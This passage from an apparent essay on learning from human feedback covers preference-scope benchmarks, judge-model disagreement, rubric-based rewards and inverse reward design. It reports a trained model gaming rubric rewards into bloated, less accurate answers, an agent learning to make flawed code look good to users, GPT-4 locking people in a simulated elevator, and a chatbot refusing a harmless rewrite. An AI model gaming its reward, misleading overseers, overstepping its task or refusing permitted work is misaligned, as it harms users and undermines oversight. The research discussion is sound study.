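Putting the remark in the prompt had the strongest effect, but the effect spilled over into answers where the remark didn't apply, even with an instruction to apply it selectively. C3PO kept most of the effect and removed most of the spillover. The preference loss alone had the weakest effect and the most spillover, so turning a remark into comparisons isn't enough if all the comparisons come from cases where the remark applies.

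GPT-4 determined where each remark applied, wrote many of the test requests and scored most of the answers. A good result therefore means that the small model learned the scope GPT-4 assigned to the remark, which may not be the scope the person who made it intended. The mushroom guides gave a clue about scope when they switched from instructions to descriptions for longer visits, but "don't be so blunt" is worded the same whether the writer means this story or everything the model writes.

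Many assistants now save remarks as text instead of training on them. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to write formal messages, such as a letter to a tax agent, for users with stored preferences like a humorous tone or bold text. Human annotators had decided which preferences suited each message. GPT-5.2 applied 87% of the suitable preferences but also 41% of the unsuitable ones, and Gemini 3 Pro applied 89% and 86%. When the prompt told them to leave out unsuitable preferences, the two models applied only 22% and 13% of those, and still applied nearly all the suitable preferences they had applied before. The 2024 model lost much more of the wanted effect when it had to reason about scope, although the two tests are too different for a direct comparison.

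The newest test, *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), is harder. It keeps the preference and the request the same and changes only the circumstances. In one example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. She can afford the hand-poured coffee in one version, but in the other she has only enough credit for coffee from an urn. In the second version, Claude Opus 5 chose the urn coffee when it picked from a list of replies, but when it wrote its own reply, it told her to skip the urn and visit another shop.

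Across eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, both written answers suited their circumstances in only 4% to 18% of scored pairs. The models followed the preference in both versions in 71% to 92% of pairs. A stricter prompt lowered this rate from 71% to 54% for GPT-6 Astra, a smaller effect than in the test with formal letters. One likely reason is that it is common knowledge that a tax agent doesn't want jokes, whereas in the coffee case the model must work out what the user's circumstances imply.

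Some of these failures are debatable, since a person who drinks only hand-poured coffee might well prefer to wait. The researchers excluded answers that gave one recommendation for each possible situation. Other AI models wrote the cases and judged the answers.

Comparisons can also leave the scope of a preference unclear. If the writer picks the gentler comments on her story, that choice doesn't show whether she would also pick the gentler answer about medicines. A learner needs comparisons from both fiction and other subjects to find out where the preference applies. She can limit it to fiction in a few words by saying "don't be so blunt about my fiction".

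### How much readers disagree

Even when a principle clearly applies, a model has to interpret it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in which GPT-4 controlled an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. After learning that the city was under lockdown because of a virus, the model locked a couple in the elevator to keep them safe.

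In Constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its answers in light of a randomly chosen principle, and later judges which of two answers follows a principle better. How the model interprets the principles therefore affects what the next model learns.

A study by He and colleagues took 56 principles from the constitution Anthropic had published at the time and asked five open models whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the cases. For the principle that an answer should show a desire "solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of cases.

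These figures make the disagreement look worse than it is, because unanimity among five judges is a strict test. If each judge independently departed from the usual reading 13% of the time, at least one would dissent in about half of the cases. The researchers also turned principles of the form "choose the response that most supports freedom" into requirements of the form "your response must support freedom". People who disagree about whether a film is violent can still agree about which of two films is more violent, and the same may be true of models applying principles to responses. The comparative wording that Constitutional AI uses might therefore produce more agreement.

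Telling the models how to read a principle, such as by its exact words or by its purpose, usually made them more consistent, but the instructions that worked best varied by principle.

A longer document doesn't remove the problem. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight et al., 2025) tested the Model Spec, in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave. Three judge models read the whole document and decided whether each of 5,000 answers complied with it. Pairs of judges agreed 68% to 77% of the time. Judges flagging answers at random at the same average rate would have agreed about 52% of the time.

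In one case, a user asked a chatbot to rewrite her great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis, and the chatbot declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the refusal acceptable because the Model Spec lets a chatbot push back politely when a request goes against the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet judged it a violation because users may ask for changes to content they provide. Both verdicts are based on passages in the Model Spec, which doesn't settle which passage should take priority.

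The researchers designed the requests to set one value against another, so ordinary requests should cause less disagreement. When OpenAI's models gave very different answers to a request, all five were more likely to break the Model Spec (5.1% of requests, compared with 1.1% of randomly chosen ones). Many of the requests that divided the models exposed contradictions or ambiguities in the spec that OpenAI could fix.

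People don't apply principles consistently either. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compared written principles with people's choices in two public safety datasets. According to the summary in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), the principles conflicted or gave no clear guidance in a large share of cases, and annotators disagreed even when all the relevant principles favoured the same answer. Chatbots such as GPT-4o also prioritised the principles differently from what people's choices implied. A choice that goes against every principle might be careless, or might reveal something the principles left out.

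How closely models' ratings match people's depends on the criterion. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five models and three people rated answers to questions about culture. On the quality of the answers, the models agreed with people 88% as well as the people agreed with one another. On two criteria that were more subjective, they agreed 58% and 66% as well. Bluntness is probably one of the more subjective criteria too.

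Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, found that clearer rubric wording can make models agree more with each other without making them agree more with people. They had a model rewrite the parts of a rubric on which five judge models, including Claude Opus 5.5, disagreed most. For summaries of news articles, agreement among the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. For medical conversations and casual dialogue, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement. A developer who measured clarity by how well the judges agreed would have wrongly concluded that the news-summary rubric had become a better guide to what people value.

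Judge models do better with narrow criteria. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge model and human annotators agreed on 89% of 664 rubric items. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, reports substantial agreement between judge models and attributes it to items that each check one thing and make sense on their own. A developer could similarly replace "not blunt" with "mentions a strength before a weakness" and "avoids the word 'boring'". Judge models would apply these items consistently, but a comment could satisfy both and the writer might still find it blunt.

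### Satisfying the rubric but not the reader

Disagreement between judges matters more when their verdicts are used to train a model. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model to answer medical and science questions, using rubric scores as the reward. They wanted to distinguish the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric.

To measure the judge's mistakes, a panel of three stronger models reviewed rubric items that the judge had newly marked as satisfied since the previous check. When the judge was GPT-4o-mini, a weak model, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of these items early in the medical training and 65% by the end. Often a rejected item had two parts and the answer met only one. With a stronger judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

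Training with a stronger judge didn't fix the gaps in the rubrics. When the panel used the medical rubrics to compare answers from before and after this training, it preferred the later answers for 86% of questions. Without a rubric, it preferred the earlier ones for 78%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 9% to checking facts or penalising unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues think this may explain the decline, because listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could be misleading or bloated. "Don't be so blunt" is a remark about unwanted content, so it falls in the 9%. If a developer restates it as "includes an encouraging remark", the model can meet that criterion by adding praise and leaving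 the blunt comments unchanged.

This is some of the best evidence for comparisons, because an overall choice exposed a failure that the written criteria had rewarded. Even though choices in the study of lawyers tended to favour longer answers, the choices here went against them. But AI models made all these choices, and the researchers ran each version of the training only once.

Newer methods try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so the rubric varies during training. It also tracks the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge. A growing gap suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge, while a constant gap may only mean that one judge tends to give higher scores. *RubricArmor* (2026) finds and repairs defects in a rubric before training begins.

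### Treating the words as evidence

Another safeguard is to assume from the start that the stated objective is incomplete. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat a reward function written by a designer as evidence about what the designer wants in the situations she had in mind. In other situations, the robot stays uncertain. They write this as

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w · φ̃) / Z(w)

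Here w̃ is the stated reward function, M is the setting the designer had in mind, and w is one possibility for what she really wants. φ̃ gives the average features of the behaviour that the stated reward function produces in that setting, and β is how good she is at choosing what to state. Z(w) is the sum of the exponential term over everything she could have stated. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to pragmatic interpretation, with the designer as the speaker and the reward function as the sentence. They didn't test the formula on actual sentences, but a robot that can turn a remark into a reward function could use it.

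Suppose the woman in the kitchen says "keep away from the stove". The short route passes the stove and takes 4 seconds, while the long route avoids it and takes 6. The robot loses 1 point per second. It assigns a 50% probability that she minds the arm passing the stove, which would deduct another 10 points, and a 50% probability that she doesn't mind at all.

If she minds, the long route is worth −6 to her and the short one −14, so with β = 1 she would almost certainly make this remark. If she doesn't mind, the long route is still worth −6 but the short one is worth −4, and she would make the remark only 12% of the time. After hearing it, the robot is 89% sure that she minds.

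A week later, someone has left a lit candle on the counter beneath the long route. A third route avoids both the stove and the candle but takes 8 seconds. There was no candle when she spoke, so her remark would have produced the same behaviour whatever she thinks about candles, and the robot can't learn her view of them from it. Suppose the robot has no idea whether passing over a candle subtracts 10 points, makes no difference or adds 10 points.

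| Route | If the candle is bad | If it doesn't matter | If it is good | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long route, over the candle | −16 | −6 | +4 | −6 | −16 |
| Around the stove and the candle | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that follows the remark literally gives the candle no weight and passes over it. A robot that maximises the average reward does the same, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the option with the best worst case, which here means going around the candle. Under both rules, the robot avoids the short route past the stove.

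They tested this in a simulated landscape. The designer wrote a reward function for maps with grass and dirt, and the robot had to cross maps that also contained lava. It reliably avoided the lava when it had a sensor for each type of ground, and it could also avoid lava with only raw measurements and no lava sensor. But when a classifier first labelled every square as grass, dirt or target, all the methods did worse, because some lava squares looked like the target. Similarly, the kitchen robot can avoid the candle only if it can tell that something new is there.

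The method also makes a robot avoid harmless things, so a new fruit bowl would cause the same detour as a candle. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot to need to ask the designer about such cases. The robot also has to know which situations she had in mind. If candles often stood on the counter and she never mentioned them, her silence would be evidence that they don't bother her. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to designers who write a separate reward function for each environment. The robot combines these functions as separate pieces of evidence, so nobody has to find one rule that works everywhere.

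A language model could improve the robot's starting beliefs, since it has been trained on many warnings about open flames. But the robot would then rely on the model's assumptions, which also lead judge models to interpret the same principle differently. Inverse reward design helps by flagging those assumptions for checking when the present situation differs from the ones the speaker had in mind in a way that could change the decision. For the same reason, a remark about comments on fiction should have little influence on an answer about medicines.

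### Rare dangers and trusted interpreters

The woman could have prevented the problem with the candle by saying "never pass over an open flame", even if no recording showed the arm doing so. Language therefore has its greatest advantage over comparisons when a danger is rare, serious and easy to name. It doesn't help with dangers that nobody thinks of until they see them, but a comparison can catch those if one of the trajectories shows them.

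Comparisons also don't depend on an interpreter. The writer can reject the new comments on her story if she dislikes them, even when every judge model classifies them as not blunt.

Developers can use people's choices to control how a model interprets a principle. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) quotes the researchers behind Constitutional AI, who worried that a principle as general as doing what is good for humanity "leaves the interpretation" to the AI system. The paper recommends adding human decisions about particular cases, drawn from many contexts and cultures. These would illustrate what each principle means, much as precedents do in law. For "don't be so blunt", they might include one choice about a short story and another about a dangerous mixture of medicines.

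*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. It holds that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so a system should treat preferences as evidence about those things and not aim to satisfy them for their own sake. The paper also distinguishes judging that something is good of its kind from preferring it all things considered. The writer may think that blunt comments are better editing and still not want to read them tonight, so her choice of the gentle comments doesn't show which judgement she was making. The paper recommends aligning an AI system with norms suited to its social role, such as those of a good editor.

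*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that interacting with an AI system changes what people prefer. A chatbot that praises every draft may lead a writer to expect praise, and her later choices will then favour praise. Developers who measure success by satisfied preferences can't distinguish this chatbot from one that respects her judgement.

The argument somewhat favors language feedback, because people state and debate norms in words. But a remark can also express a passing mood, and someone still has to interpret the norms. A defender of preferences could reply that a choice at least comes from the person affected, while a developer who claims to serve that person's deeper values may override them.

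### When people cannot judge the behaviour

Suppose an AI agent produces two versions of a large program, and both seem to work. The user can't tell that one has a security flaw, so she will choose based on what she can see, such as speed or appearance. Training on many such choices would teach the agent to make programs look good to her. She could compare the versions again after using them for a month, but a serious flaw might still not be apparent.

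A user can say "never delete customer records without asking me" without reading any code. Ordinary software can enforce a rule this specific by blocking any deletion she hasn't approved. But a rule such as "make it secure" needs a judge that understands the code, and if she can't check the judge's verdicts, she has to trust its interpretation of "secure".

A few experts might be able to evaluate the work. Training a judge on their written critiques would probably make it more robust than training it on scores alone, as in Ye and Benton's study, but only if the critiques are sound.

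Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign that doesn't require a stronger judge. They measured how closely the model's ordinary answers resembled those it gave with the rubric in its prompt. With the weak judge, the resemblance stopped increasing at about the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the weak judge's scores kept rising. A developer could use this measure to decide when to stop training. But it shows only whether the model is still learning to follow the rubric, so it can't reveal whether the rubric omits something important.

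Under inverse reward design, the agent would act cautiously or ask a question when it meets something its user didn't have in mind. Asking works well for the candle, because the woman knows what a flame can do. It works less well if the agent asks whether to replace one encryption method with another and the user understands neither. The agent would have to explain the consequences in terms she can judge, such as who could read her customers' records, and her answer would be only as reliable as that explanation.
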